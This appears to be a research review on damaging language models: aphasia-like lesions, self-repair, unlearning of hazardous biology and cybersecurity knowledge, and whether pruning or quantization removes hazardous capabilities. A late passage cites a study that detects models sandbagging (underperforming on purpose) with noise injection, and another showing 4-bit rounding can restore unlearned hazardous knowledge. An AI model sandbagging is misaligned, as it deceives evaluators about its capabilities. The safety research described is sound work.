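Wang and Bagci compare two of these patterns with semantic dementia. Patients lose rare words before common ones, and they can often still recognise a thing they can't name, just as the models can often still choose an answer they can't write. Patients and models also both tend to replace a rare answer with a more familiar one. The researchers claim a resemblance only in what is lost and in what order, and they rely on published findings about patients.

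The models only partly resemble patients with semantic dementia. Familiarity affected the patients' naming but not their sorting of pictures, whereas the models retained common capitals better even when they only had to choose an answer. This may be because choosing between four capitals requires finer distinctions than sorting animals from plants. The patients also keep much of their ability to reason until late in the disease, while damage throughout a language model disrupts longer sums more easily than shorter ones. Semantic dementia mostly spares the brain areas that support reasoning, whereas uniform damage affects the whole model.

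It is also unclear how far the results extend to larger models. All eight models tested date from 2024, and the largest is small by current standards. Within the Qwen family, agreement between kinds of random damage fell from 0.96 to 0.91 and then 0.76 as the models grew from 1.5 to 14 billion weights, then rose to 0.84 at 32 billion.

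## Lesions of chosen parts and artificial aphasia, 2025 to 2026

In Wang and Bagci's models, abilities failed in a similar order under most kinds of random damage. Abilities may fail in a different order when the damage is to a chosen part. This is consistent with Jackson's law, under which a local lesion should impair only what the damaged part represents. The effects of local damage are easier to test in language models than in patients, because researchers can damage any part of a model by any amount and then start again from the intact model.

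### A few neurons on which everything depends

The most extreme local lesions destroy a model's ability to use language at all. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights for the smallest set of neurons whose loss would cripple each one. They added noise to a short text, ranked the neurons by how much their activity changed, and switched them off from the top of the list until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. At a perplexity of 10, the model is about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

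Switching off between 3 and 45 neurons was enough to severely impair a language model. In Qwen2.5-72B, switching off three neurons raised perplexity on encyclopedia text from 10 to about 22,000. That model and two others of similar size scored zero afterward on all seven benchmarks, including mathematics, programming, factual questions and instruction following.

One of the seven, GPQA-Diamond, is a four-option test, so a score of zero means the models no longer gave usable answers. The score doesn't show whether their knowledge of science survived. The lesion had removed the ability to produce a sensible next word, which is about the simplest thing a language model does. The more complex abilities were lost too because they depend on it.

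The collapse is also sudden. Llama-3.2-1B has four critical neurons. Switching off any three of them raised its perplexity from 18 to at most 25, but switching off all four raised it to 1.6 million. Perplexity is a coarse measure, so mathematical ability may have declined earlier, but basic language went from nearly intact to absent in one step. Which neurons are switched off matters far more than how many, since switching off up to 1,000 random neurons in the largest models raised perplexity only gradually.

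Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025) found the same weakness in models that describe pictures (*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*). Switching off five neurons in the language part of LLaVA-1.5 stopped it from producing text. InstructBLIP failed only after losing between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons, depending on the object in the picture. Damage to the vision parts made the models worse at understanding pictures but did not stop them from producing text.

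Lu and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Alexos and colleagues, in which models that gradually lost connections and neurons failed at mathematical reasoning before language, as Jackson's rule predicts. Whether mathematics fails before language therefore depends on which neurons the researchers remove.

### Damage to attention and feed-forward parts

Most local lesions are less drastic. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) compared damage to the attention heads with damage to the feed-forward parts in five models of about a billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each lesion zeroed 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the weights in one of seven components of a single layer.

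The lesioned models answered 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, a written test based on the ones clinicians use. The prompts cover free writing, understanding words, understanding sentences and repetition. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms.

Feed-forward and attention lesions did similar amounts of harm, with at least one symptom in 59.4% and 56.8% of responses respectively. Vague, formulaic or off-topic text was more common after feed-forward lesions, while trouble with fluency and phonology, such as false starts and words with the wrong sounds, was relatively more common after attention lesions. These differences recurred in all three families but were small, the largest being 2.2 percentage points for unclear meaning.

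The symptoms also depended on the depth of the lesion. Several problems with meaning were most common after damage to the first half of the layers. Missing function words and word endings were most common after damage to the earliest layers. Phonological and fluency symptoms peaked with lesions about 60% of the way through the network, and lesions beyond about 70% had almost no effect.

This fits poorly with any ranking by complexity. Expressing a clear meaning in a grammatical sentence seems more complex than getting the sounds of a word right, yet either can suffer more, depending on which layer is damaged. Roll and colleagues suggest that early layers determine meaning and grammar, and that later layers, closer to the output, turn them into text.

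They also scored 6,000 human responses in the same way, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia.

| Symptom | Human responses | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off-topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The models' symptoms also combined differently from people's. Of 306 human texts that specialists had checked, 50 fitted a classical type of aphasia, compared with none of 255 texts from models. Some of the repetition probably came from the test, because the models always wrote the most probable next word, which encourages loops. But if damaged language failed according to a general rule, the human and model results should have been more alike.

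### Aiming at grammar or meaning

Other researchers tried to produce a particular type of aphasia. Broca's aphasia mainly disrupts grammar, whereas people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for separate parts of a model that support grammar and meaning.

The researchers used OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 16 layers contains 64 small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to eight of them. The researchers overwrote one expert at a time with random weights and tested the model after each change. To test how well it handled meaning, they had it rate the similarity between sentences and correlated its ratings with people's. For grammar, they counted how often it assigned a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair than to the incorrect one.

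Overwriting the most important 10% of the experts that mattered for meaning cut the correlation from 0.569 to 0.107. The equivalent lesion for grammar cut accuracy from 75.4% to 57.4%. Guessing would get half of the grammar pairs right, so the chance-corrected grammar score fell to 29% of its intact level, compared with 19% for the correlation. Meaning suffered a little more, even though fewer experts had affected it and its lesion therefore covered only about half as many.

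The resemblance to patients rests largely on a few samples of text. When prompted for instructions on making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, the model lesioned for meaning produced rambling text about "the process of a process", and the one lesioned for grammar repeated the word "classic". The two functions also overlapped partly. Four experts were among the 15 most important for both tests, and the researchers left these out of the larger lesions to make the deficits more specific. They reported each lesion's effect only on the test it was aimed at, so the scores don't establish a double dissociation.

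Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, added random lesions of the same size as a control. They trained copies of OLMoE and its conventional counterpart, OLMo, on transcripts from patients with each type of aphasia. They ranked the components by how much each contributed to this training, then damaged up to the top 2% in the original models.

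The test was a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, which is scored from 0 to 100, with anything below 93.8 counting as aphasia. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so even a slight loss would have put them below the cutoff. Both kinds of lesion lowered the score, but targeted lesions lowered it much more. With 2% of the components damaged, the randomly lesioned models still did fairly well.

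Targeting clearly matters, but this comparison doesn't show what the targeted components do. The components that contribute most to learning patients' speech may also contribute most to learning any text. A third lesion, chosen by training on healthy people's speech, would help rule this out. The total score also combines speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, so it measures the severity of the aphasia but not its type. In OLMo, Broca and Wernicke lesions ended at similar scores. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesions did more harm, which may mean that dividing a model into experts separates its functions somewhat.

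### Matching individual patients

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed comparison in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, using records of 278 people with aphasia after a stroke, each of whom had named 175 pictures. They sorted every response into one of seven categories. For a picture of a butterfly, "moth" is a semantic error, "buttercup" is a formal error because it only sounds similar, and "flitterfly" is a neologism, or invented word.

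The researchers tested LLaVA 1.6 on the 158 pictures that it named correctly when intact. Each lesion added noise to a random share of the units in one of the 40 layers of the model's language part. Varying the layer, the share and the amount of noise gave 4,000 settings, and they ran each with 50 different random choices.

For 97.8% of the patients, at least one of these 200,000 runs matched the number of responses in six or more of the seven categories, to within the normal variation between two tests of the same person. A match is much easier to find among so many runs. When the researchers instead used the median result across the random choices for each selected setting, the figure fell to 55.8%.

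The model produced too few formal errors, in which a similar-sounding real word replaces the target. These made up at most about 3.5% of its responses when averaged over the layers, and 8.4% in the most susceptible layer, compared with an average of 38% in patients who made mainly this kind of error. Yang and colleagues explain that the model doesn't organise words by sound, so damage more easily turns "butterfly" into a similar-sounding nonword than into "buttercup". The gap depends on how the intact system stores words, not on how complex the error is.

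Jackson still expected losses within the damaged part to follow an order, and they did in the later layers of LLaVA. As noise increased there, the model replaced correct names first with related words and then with nonwords, so it lost the exact name before the general meaning, as in semantic dementia. With damage to the first ten layers, it switched much more abruptly to nonwords or no answer. Averaged over all doses of noise, the model named 20% of pictures correctly with damage to the first layer and 72% with damage to the last.

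These findings seem to disagree with those of Roll and colleagues about where meaning is vulnerable. Semantic naming errors came mainly from damage to the middle and later layers, whereas unclear meaning in free text came mainly from damage to early ones. The two studies tested different models and counted different things as semantic. Damage to early layers also often stopped LLaVA from answering at all, which left fewer chances for semantic errors such as "moth" for "butterfly".

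### Are the functions really in one place?

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) addresses a puzzle raised by all these experiments. Models can lose many attention heads with little effect, which suggests that the models' functions are widely distributed. Yet damaging a few neurons can destroy their language ability, and some lesions seem to produce specific deficits.

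The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia retelling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich. They also trained it to recognise text scrambled in ways no patient would produce. They then searched 11 models for small sets of attention heads whose removal made a model's answer resemble one of three targets: aphasia in general, Broca's aphasia or Wernicke's aphasia. They found such a set in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the answers that the seven models in the main comparison gave after heads were removed.

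However, the heads do not appear to have separate functions. For the same model and task, the Broca and Wernicke lesions shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, about three times the overlap expected by chance. The lesions also impaired language on new prompts, but they produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers. Removing a set of heads responsible for grammar should break grammar in any story, but the search had found heads that mattered for one particular answer.

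The researchers also imitated aphasia without removing anything. They calculated how a model's internal activity differed, on average, between reading patients' transcripts and reading healthy people's, then added that difference to its activity as it wrote. On new prompts, the classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 when the same models were lesioned. The difference between the two types of speech is therefore present in the model's activity, but it isn't located in a removable set of heads.

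### Self-repair

Small lesions are hard to interpret for another reason. When researchers switch off one component, later components often change their output in a way that makes up for part of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls this self-repair and illustrates it with a simple model:

y = x + f(x, u)

Here u is the input, x is a component that normally passes u on, and f is a later component. While x equals u, f adds nothing. If an ablation sets x to zero, f supplies u instead. The output y is u in both cases, so an experimenter who looked only at y would conclude that x did nothing.

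Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, switched off single attention heads in several families of models. The models' self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, and it sometimes overcompensated for the missing head.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured where the repair comes from. Their prompts were sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They damaged the heads that retrieve the right name and tracked the answer margin between the two names. The loss at the output is

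H = D − R − B − N

D is the contribution lost from the damaged heads. R comes from heads that normally reduce the lead of whichever name is ahead, and that subtract less when the right name's lead shrinks. B is the net change in all other components, and N corrects for a final rescaling of the signal.

In one test, researchers used deliberately crude rounding to reduce the weights of ten attention heads in Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million weights, to 4 bits. The heads' contribution to the margin fell by 1.70, but the margin itself fell by only 0.54, from an average of 4.31 in the intact model. A test of accuracy would probably have found almost no damage, because other components made up for two-thirds of the loss and the remaining margin was still large.

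R cannot exceed what the opposing heads subtract in the intact model. In GPT-2 XL they subtracted 0.41, and switching off ten retrieval heads had already reduced that by 0.32. This form of repair can therefore hide a small loss but can add little more as the lesion grows.

To confirm that the responses made a difference, Gupta and colleagues repeated some lesions while holding the main responding heads at their normal output.

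| Weights in the model | Contribution removed | Loss of margin | Loss with these responses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, the repair left the margin slightly larger than before the damage. In the three largest, more than half of the loss remained after the repair. Roll and colleagues found that ablating a single layer caused no detectable symptoms in a model with 7 billion weights. This does not necessarily contradict Gupta and colleagues' result, because they compared equal losses, and one layer may do a smaller share of the work in a larger model. Gupta and colleagues also tested only one narrow skill.

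Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that anything takes over at all. They studied how four models of 7 to 9 billion weights judge statements true or false. One or two neurons accounted for just over half of the difference between the right and wrong verdicts. Instead of switching these neurons off, the researchers changed their signal in steps and measured the contribution, E, of later components:

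E = a + γλ

The dose λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The constants a and γ are specific to the component. If γ is negative, the component opposes the signal even in the intact model, and its contribution rises steadily as the signal weakens. A true backup would stay inactive until the signal loss reached some threshold.

Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those worked against the signal. The straight line also predicted responses to doses that the researchers had not used to fit it. But they had picked components associated with words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not be typical. On this account, what looks like a rescue is the removal of opposition that was already present in the intact model. Either way, the effect of removing one component understates how much the intact model relied on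 it. An ability that survives a small lesion may be simple, or other parts of the network may offset the damage.

Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, switched off the units most important for faces in a network that recognises faces and objects. Its accuracy on faces fell from 92.5% to 30.5%. Retraining fully restored this accuracy, even when those units stayed off throughout.

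The lesioned mixture-of-experts model recovered less. Wang and colleagues kept its damaged experts fixed and trained the rest on everyday conversations, which raised grammar accuracy from 57.4% to 65.4%. Training on grammar examples like those in the test raised it to 98.9%. Because this is well above the intact model's 75.4%, much of the gain must have been new learning.

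## Unlearning hazardous knowledge and what is lost with it, 2024 to 2026

Unlearning also damages a chosen part of a model, but engineers choose that part by subject instead of location. They pick the text that the model should forget, and training determines which weights change. When the method is precise, the model loses most of its knowledge of the target subject, some knowledge of the most closely related subjects, and little else. The loss seems to depend much less on how complex a subject is than on how closely it is related to the target.

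### How representation misdirection works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), one of the best-known methods. RMU scrambles the model's activations, the numbers one layer passes to the next, whenever the input is about the unwanted subject.

Like most unlearning methods, RMU needs forget data and retain data. It works as follows:

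1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model for reference.
2. Choose one layer, usually an early one, and pick a random direction for its activations.
3. Give the model forget text, and measure how far its activations are from a point a long way along that direction.
4. Give both models retain text, and measure how far apart their activations are.
5. Adjust the weights to shrink both distances, and repeat.

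Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write the quantity to minimize as:

L = L_F + α · L_R

L_F = sum of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens of a forget text

L_R = sum of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over the tokens of a retain text

M(t) is the activation for token t in the model being updated, and M₀(t) is the activation for the same token in the frozen copy. The random direction is u, and c sets how far along u the target lies.

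L_F pushes the activations for every forget text towards the same meaningless point, so later layers receive little usable information. L_R keeps the activations for other text where they were. The multiplier α balances the two terms and needs tuning for each model. Li and colleagues set it to 5,000 for one model and 7 for another.

They changed only the chosen layer and the two before it. In an early version, called CUT, they calculated the direction instead of choosing it at random. They subtracted the model's activations for "You are an expert at" a subject from those for "You are a novice at" it. The 2024 scores given here come from CUT.

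### A test of hazardous knowledge

The same paper introduced WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 4,157 four-option questions, with 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the specialists who wrote the questions asked about knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms one component of the dangerous material.

They also removed 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the published biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the published questions seem to be a reasonable proxy for the removed ones.

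WMDP mostly tests specific knowledge, and is a much weaker test of whether a model can carry out tasks with many steps. A low score suggests that the model lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a high score doesn't show that it could help, because it might be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

The forget data for biology were the research papers behind the questions, and those for cybersecurity were passages from a code-sharing site. The retain data were encyclopedia articles. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing, but the method worked better without them. Training on retain data too similar to the target can teach the model what it is supposed to forget. Without these texts, harmless biology knowledge had little direct protection.

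### What the models lost in 2024

Li and colleagues applied unlearning to biology and cybersecurity together in two models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. They excluded chemistry because they weren't sure that the benefit would outweigh the drawbacks. The table gives the scores before and after unlearning in per cent, and the share of each original score that remained, corrected for guessing.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Share kept | Yi-34B | Share kept |
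|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 → 29.3 | 11% | 76.3 → 30.9 | 12% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 → 24.9 | −1% | 45.8 → 29.2 | 20% |
| WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | 44.2 → 40.5 | 81% | 54.4 → 50.2 | 86% |
| Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | −8% | 56.6 → 27.7 | 9% |
| Computer security | 63 → 50 | 66% | 84 → 46 | 36% |
| College biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 98% | 88.2 → 81.9 | 90% |
| College computer science | 50 → 47 | 88% | 67 → 52 | 64% |
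| All of MMLU | 58.5 → 57.0 | 96% | 72.9 → 69.0 | 92% |

The hazard scores fell almost to chance, while the overall MMLU score hardly changed. But the models lost their knowledge of introductory virology along with the hazardous biology, and much of their knowledge of computer security. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so losing one completely barely changes the average.

Complexity is a poor explanation for this pattern, since the models lost introductory virology but kept college biology. Difficulty could still explain the biology results, because the intact models did worse on virology. It can't explain the computing results, because both models started out better at computer security than at college computer science, yet lost more of their ability in computer security.

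How dangerous the knowledge is doesn't predict whether the models lose it either. They lost harmless virology, which resembles text in the forget data, but kept most of their hazardous chemistry, which was not in that data.

Li and colleagues also made Zephyr-7B forget three ordinary subjects, using textbooks as forget data. Unlearning law cut its jurisprudence score from 71.3% to 32.4%, which left 16% of the original score after correction for guessing. Unlearning economics left 57% of its econometrics score. Unlearning physics left 89% of its mathematics score, although physics relies heavily on mathematics.

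One likely reason is that the researchers had removed most equations and exercises from the textbooks, so the forget data contained little mathematics. The mathematics result is also weak evidence, because the intact model scored less than ten points above guessing.

### Why similar knowledge suffers

A simplified case shows how closeness can determine what is lost. Suppose a layer multiplies its input, x, by a table of weights. One training step on a forget example adds d·xᵀ to the table, where d depends on how the output should change. For any other input, y, the output then changes by

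(d·xᵀ)·y = d · (x · y)

The ratio of the side effect on y to the change for x is (x · y) / (x · x). If x is (3, 4) and y is (4, 3), the ratio is 24/25, so y changes 96% as much as x. If y is (−4, 3), the ratio is zero and y doesn't change. The side effect depends on how much the two activations overlap, not on how complex the knowledge is.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, estimated how much unlearning one fact disturbs others in a small Llama model by comparing the weight changes for each fact. The changes for "The capital of France is Paris" were 84% similar to those for "The capital of Spain is Madrid", but only 4 to 12% similar to those for unrelated facts, such as what salt contains or Mozart's nationality. All these facts are about equally simple, so complexity can't explain the difference. The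 percentages don't translate directly into wrong answers.

The effect also depended on wording. For the same fact about Paris, it was 54% in German but only 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. In the model, a different fact in nearly the same English words was closer to the original than the same fact in another language was. Closeness here means that the model represents two subjects similarly, which only partly depends on how people would classify them.

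CIR tries to prevent the side effects by filtering out whatever many texts have in common before it calculates each weight change. It first removes the average activation, then the directions in which activations vary most:

a_pure = a′ − Σ (a′ · pᵢ) pᵢ

Here a′ is the activation without its average direction, and the pᵢ are the main directions of variation. The researchers removed 24 of these directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients, which determine how training changes the weights. The remaining parts of the activations and gradients are more specific to the fact being unlearned.

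Sondej and Yang ran unlearning on Llama-3.1-8B until its error in predicting encyclopedia text had risen by 0.1%. With the same limit, neither of two older methods lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions by more than one percentage point.

In another comparison, they allowed the error to rise by 0.5% and then tried to restore the knowledge. The model scored 57.2% on WMDP cybersecurity questions without the filter and 43.7% with it. With both the filter and an improved forgetting loss, it scored 37.4%.

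These results suggest that much of the collateral loss is avoidable. However, the general measure was an average over encyclopedia text, and the 2024 results show that an average can easily hide a loss in one subject. Sondej and Yang used ordinary biology and computing texts as retain data but gave no separate scores for subjects such as virology.

### Skills built from other skills

Abilities can also be linked because one is built from another. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied this with an artificial task in *On the creation of narrow AI*, which examines whether a network can have one narrow skill and no others.

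Their network reads 64 task bits, each a one or a zero, and four control bits that specify the task. In each of four simple tasks, it must output whether a particular set of four task bits contains an odd number of ones. The sets don't overlap, and the network must learn which bits belong to each. When all four control bits are on, it must do the same for the 16 bits in all four sets combined.

The answer to the combined task follows from the answers to the simple tasks. If the four sets contain 3, 2, 1 and 3 ones, the simple answers are odd, even, odd and odd. Three of them are odd, so the combined answer is odd, which matches the total of nine ones.

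Without the simple tasks, the network would have to find the right 16 bits directly. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, compared with about 635,000 to choose four. Finding only some of them doesn't help, because someone who knows 15 of the 16 bits can still only guess the answer.

Of 40 networks trained on both the simple tasks and the combined task, 27 learned the combined task, usually within 200 million examples. None of the 40 trained only on the combined task learned it within two billion. Networks with two hidden layers learned it faster than networks with one, and somewhat more often (27 of 40 against 19). This fits the idea that the first layer solves the simple tasks and the second combines the answers.

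If complex skills depend on simple ones in this way, damage should produce Jackson's order, just as a patient who can't sit up can't walk. But these training runs tested how networks learn the skills, not the order in which damage removes them. Michaud and colleagues also call the task fairly contrived and don't know how strong the effect is in real tasks.

### Skills spread across the network

Michaud and colleagues then tried to remove one skill and keep another. They trained networks on two families of tasks, each with three simple tasks and their combination. They removed the neurons that mattered least for the first combination to see whether the networks would lose the ability to do the second.

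The skill that pruning was meant to preserve declined quickly as neurons were removed. A little retraining could restore it, but the unwanted skill often partly remained. Pruning could not separate the two skills cleanly because they shared neurons. How much they overlapped depended on the random starting weights, and in some networks they separated well.

More training made the separation easier. The researchers trained the network only on the skill they wanted to keep, with this penalty on its weights:

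R = Σ_g √(Σ_i θᵢ²)

Each group g contains the weights θᵢ of one neuron. The penalty pushes whole neurons towards zero, which concentrates the wanted skill in fewer neurons. Pruning could then remove more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and the unwanted skill was gone at every level of pruning.

Researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B while trying to keep its ability to predict Python code. After some retraining, removing random parts worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least important for Python, so their method had not found a separate set of Python neurons. A less simple method might find more structure. They also didn't test which other skills the pruned model had lost.

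### Moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts

If hazardous knowledge has no separate place in a model, engineers can try to make one. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, did this in three mixture-of-experts models, the same kind as OLMoE. Their method, REX, has four steps:

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does. Add copies of them as new experts and weaken the originals.
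2. Continue training on both kinds of text. Among the experts, hazardous text can change only the new ones. General text can use and change only the old ones.
3. At the same time, train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts.
4. Delete the new experts, then use a light round of RMU to clean up what remains.

The table gives the scores of the original and final models in per cent. For biology, the adjacent subjects are the ten MMLU subjects on biology and health. For cybersecurity, they are the four on computer science.

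| Model and target | WMDP score | Adjacent subjects | Other MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 → 32.4 | 86.9 → 66.9 | 81.7 → 79.0 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 → 29.6 | 88.7 → 68.2 | 84.4 → 83.2 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 → 33.6 | 81.5 → 59.8 | 73.1 → 70.3 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 → 28.2 | 81.8 → 58.5 | 82.5 → 81.4 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 → 26.3 | 87.4 → 72.1 | 85.0 → 84.4 |
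| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 → 29.4 | 69.7 → 47.3 | 74.5 → 72.7 |

In all six cases, after correction for guessing, the models kept 4 to 17% of their score on the target, 50 to 75% on adjacent subjects and 94 to 99% on the rest. The adjacent subjects were mostly not harder for the intact models, which scored higher on them than on the other subjects in all three biology cases.

Jin and colleagues report that deleting the new experts lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score by less than three points when the target was biology. That figure excludes the effects of the training and cleanup. The total drop from the original model was 5.2 points, and 57% of it came from the adjacent subjects, which make up only 15% of the questions.

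The choice of experts to delete mattered. In Intern-S2, deleting the new experts before the RMU cleanup lowered the WMDP biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts instead gave an average score of 78.9% over five attempts. The overall MMLU score was about 82% either way.

Closeness to the unlearned subject doesn't explain every loss. When Gemma 4 unlearned cybersecurity, its score on arithmetic word problems fell from 71.4% to 53.6%, although arithmetic has little to do with hacking. In the other five cases, the drop was between 2.5 and 5.4 points.

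RMU alone sometimes did less collateral harm than REX. The light RMU step by itself lowered Intern-S2's WMDP biology score from 83.4% to 33.3%, but lowered its score on adjacent subjects only from 88.7% to 85.8%. The loss on adjacent subjects was much smaller than in 2024, perhaps because the retain data were now educational web pages, which cover more science. But in Gemma 4, a separately tuned version of RMU lowered the adjacent score from 81.5% to 60.4%, almost as far as REX did.

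Jin and colleagues take the small loss in Intern-S2 as a sign that RMU suppressed the answers but left the knowledge in place. Much unlearning hides knowledge without deleting it, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost the capability.

### When general ability falls too

Unlearning that is poorly targeted does not always do the most damage to the knowledge closest to its target. In 2024, Li and colleagues tested three older methods on Zephyr-7B, and two of them harmed general knowledge more than the target knowledge. After correction for guessing, one method preserved 85% of the model's original score on the WMDP biology questions but only 60% of its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The other preserved 75% and 49%, respectively.

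Some newer methods have the same problem. Jin and colleagues used one called CEU to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Qwen3.5. The WMDP score fell only from 83.2% to 81.2%, while the score on word problems fell from 85.8% to 3.8%. Word problems require many steps and a written answer, both of which make a task vulnerable to random damage. But the score for choosing the most plausible ending to a passage also fell, from 85.6% to 39.3%, so the need to write an answer can't explain all the loss.

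Protecting harmless knowledge from the same field doesn't necessarily protect the rest. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, collected 2,076 harmless questions, each matched to a hazardous request on a similar topic. The method finds the main directions, V, of the model's activations for the harmless questions and multiplies every weight change by

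P = I − V·Vᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves an activation unchanged. If an activation lies entirely within the protected directions, P maps it to zero, so the weight change has no effect on it. In the layers that Ronchetti changed, the protected directions took up only about 8% of the available dimensions on average.

| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
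| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

In three models, neither score changed much. In Granite, the WMDP score fell by 10 points and the MMLU score by 20. After correction for guessing, Granite kept 23% of its original WMDP score and 27% of its MMLU score, so it lost almost as much general knowledge as targeted knowledge. The harmless questions came from the same fields as the hazardous ones, which probably left subjects such as history and law unprotected. This version of the method also had no retain loss to preserve the model's knowledge of those subjects.

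Ronchetti reports that accuracy on harmless questions from these fields stayed above 99%, but this figure is the share of questions the model answered instead of refusing, so wrong answers count as successes. The method seems to have mostly taught Qwen3.5-4B to refuse, since the share of hazardous requests it answered fell from 22.5% to 3.9% while its WMDP score barely changed.

Even with RMU, it is hard to balance forgetting against keeping general knowledge. Atil and colleagues tested it on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using a score that multiplies success at forgetting by the general knowledge that remains. The score rose from 0.28 to 0.40 for Mistral-7B but by no more than 0.01 for the other three. A variant that adjusts the strength of the push, c, reduced Mistral's score to zero, and the researchers' own method reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score to zero. Both models then did about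 as well as guessing on general knowledge.

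## Does damage remove hazardous capabilities before benign ones?

Pruning, quantization and random noise would be an easy alternative to unlearning if hazardous capabilities failed before benign ones. The obvious test is to damage ordinary models gradually and measure both hazardous and general knowledge at each stage. No published test of this kind had turned up by November 2026.

### The nearest measurements

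In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added noise to models' weights and tested them on both WMDP and MMLU. They wanted to detect models that underperform on purpose, and they published only peak scores, which can't show which capabilities fail first.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, measured WMDP scores before and after rounding models' weights to 4 bits. Their results show that damage can bring back hazardous knowledge after unlearning. Because they rounded only models that had already gone through unlearning, the results don't show what rounding does to an ordinary model's hazardous knowledge.

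Six existing unlearning methods, two models and three subjects gave 36 comparisons. In 34 of them, rounding changed the WMDP score by between −2.7 and +5.7 percentage points. In the other two, both on cybersecurity questions in Qwen3-8B, the score rose by 11 and 13 points. The larger rise was from 27.0% to 40.3%. The model had scored 53.7% before unlearning, so after correction for guessing, its score rose from 7% to 53% of the original.

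The likely reason is that unlearning often makes a tiny change to every weight. Sadhu and colleagues estimate that in a model with 8 billion weights, such a method can move each weight by only about 0.000002 before general knowledge suffers. The values available to a 4-bit weight are at least 0.00084 apart, so rounding to 4 bits usually gives the original and changed weights the same value, which undoes the unlearning.

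### Harmful answers, refusals and general ability

A damaged model may give fewer harmful answers because it has lost the knowledge, because it refuses more often, or because it writes nonsense. Nonsense was a problem for early safety tests. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) removed 10 to 60% of the weights from models with 7 and 13 billion weights and used classifiers to rate the output. Under the crudest method, which deletes the smallest weights, toxicity fell almost to zero, but the output was no longer language. When the models had to choose between answers instead of writing them, most pruning methods left their social bias unchanged or made it worse.

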